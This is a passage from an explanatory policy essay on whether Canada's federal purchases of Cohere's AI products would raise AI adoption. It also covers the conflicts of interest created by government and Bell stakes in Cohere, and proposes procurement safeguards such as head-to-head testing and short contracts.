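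### Does buying from a champion raise adoption?

Buying Canadian and using more AI are separate goals. If a department replaces an American company's chatbot with Cohere's, Cohere gains revenue and Canada depends less on the United States, but AI adoption stays the same. Adoption rises only if the department uses AI for something new or its example persuades others to do so.

Kon was counting on the government's example, which may sway large organisations. A hospital or an insurer might trust a system more once a federal department has used it for a year with sensitive files. But these organisations would need to see results, and a non-binding agreement to run tests provides very little evidence.

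Federal contracts with Cohere are much less likely to increase AI adoption among small businesses, where it was lowest. Cohere concentrates on large, heavily regulated organisations. A plumbing company that doesn't know what AI could do for it learns little from Cohere's contract with a ministry. Training or simple off-the-shelf products would probably help it more, and it might reasonably choose an American product. A federal contract also wouldn't change the incentives of Lederman's hospitals.

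So preferring Cohere mainly changes whom the state depends on. That can be worthwhile, because Canadian courts and voters have more influence over a company in Toronto than over one in San Francisco. But Ottawa now has conflicting roles. It is investing in Cohere and testing its products, a minister has helped it find customers, and Parliament may one day regulate it. A department that bought a better model elsewhere would hurt a company in which taxpayers own shares. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) lists Bell's venture arm among Cohere's major investors, so Bell has a similar conflict on a smaller scale. Sales to Bell and the government are therefore weaker evidence of Cohere's quality than sales to a company with no stake in it.

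The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, wants Ottawa to apply criteria like those of the compute fund to federal contracts more broadly, according to McIntyre. That would bring procurement closer to what Kon wanted, but would make it easier for a weak Canadian supplier to keep a contract. Ottawa could reduce that risk by testing Cohere against rival models on each department's own work, publishing the results and keeping contracts short. It could also require the right to keep running the model if Cohere failed or was sold. Continuing to run the model would be fairly easy with open models like Command A+. Moving years of office routines off North, Cohere's agent platform, would be harder, and a department should assess that difficulty before it signs a contract.
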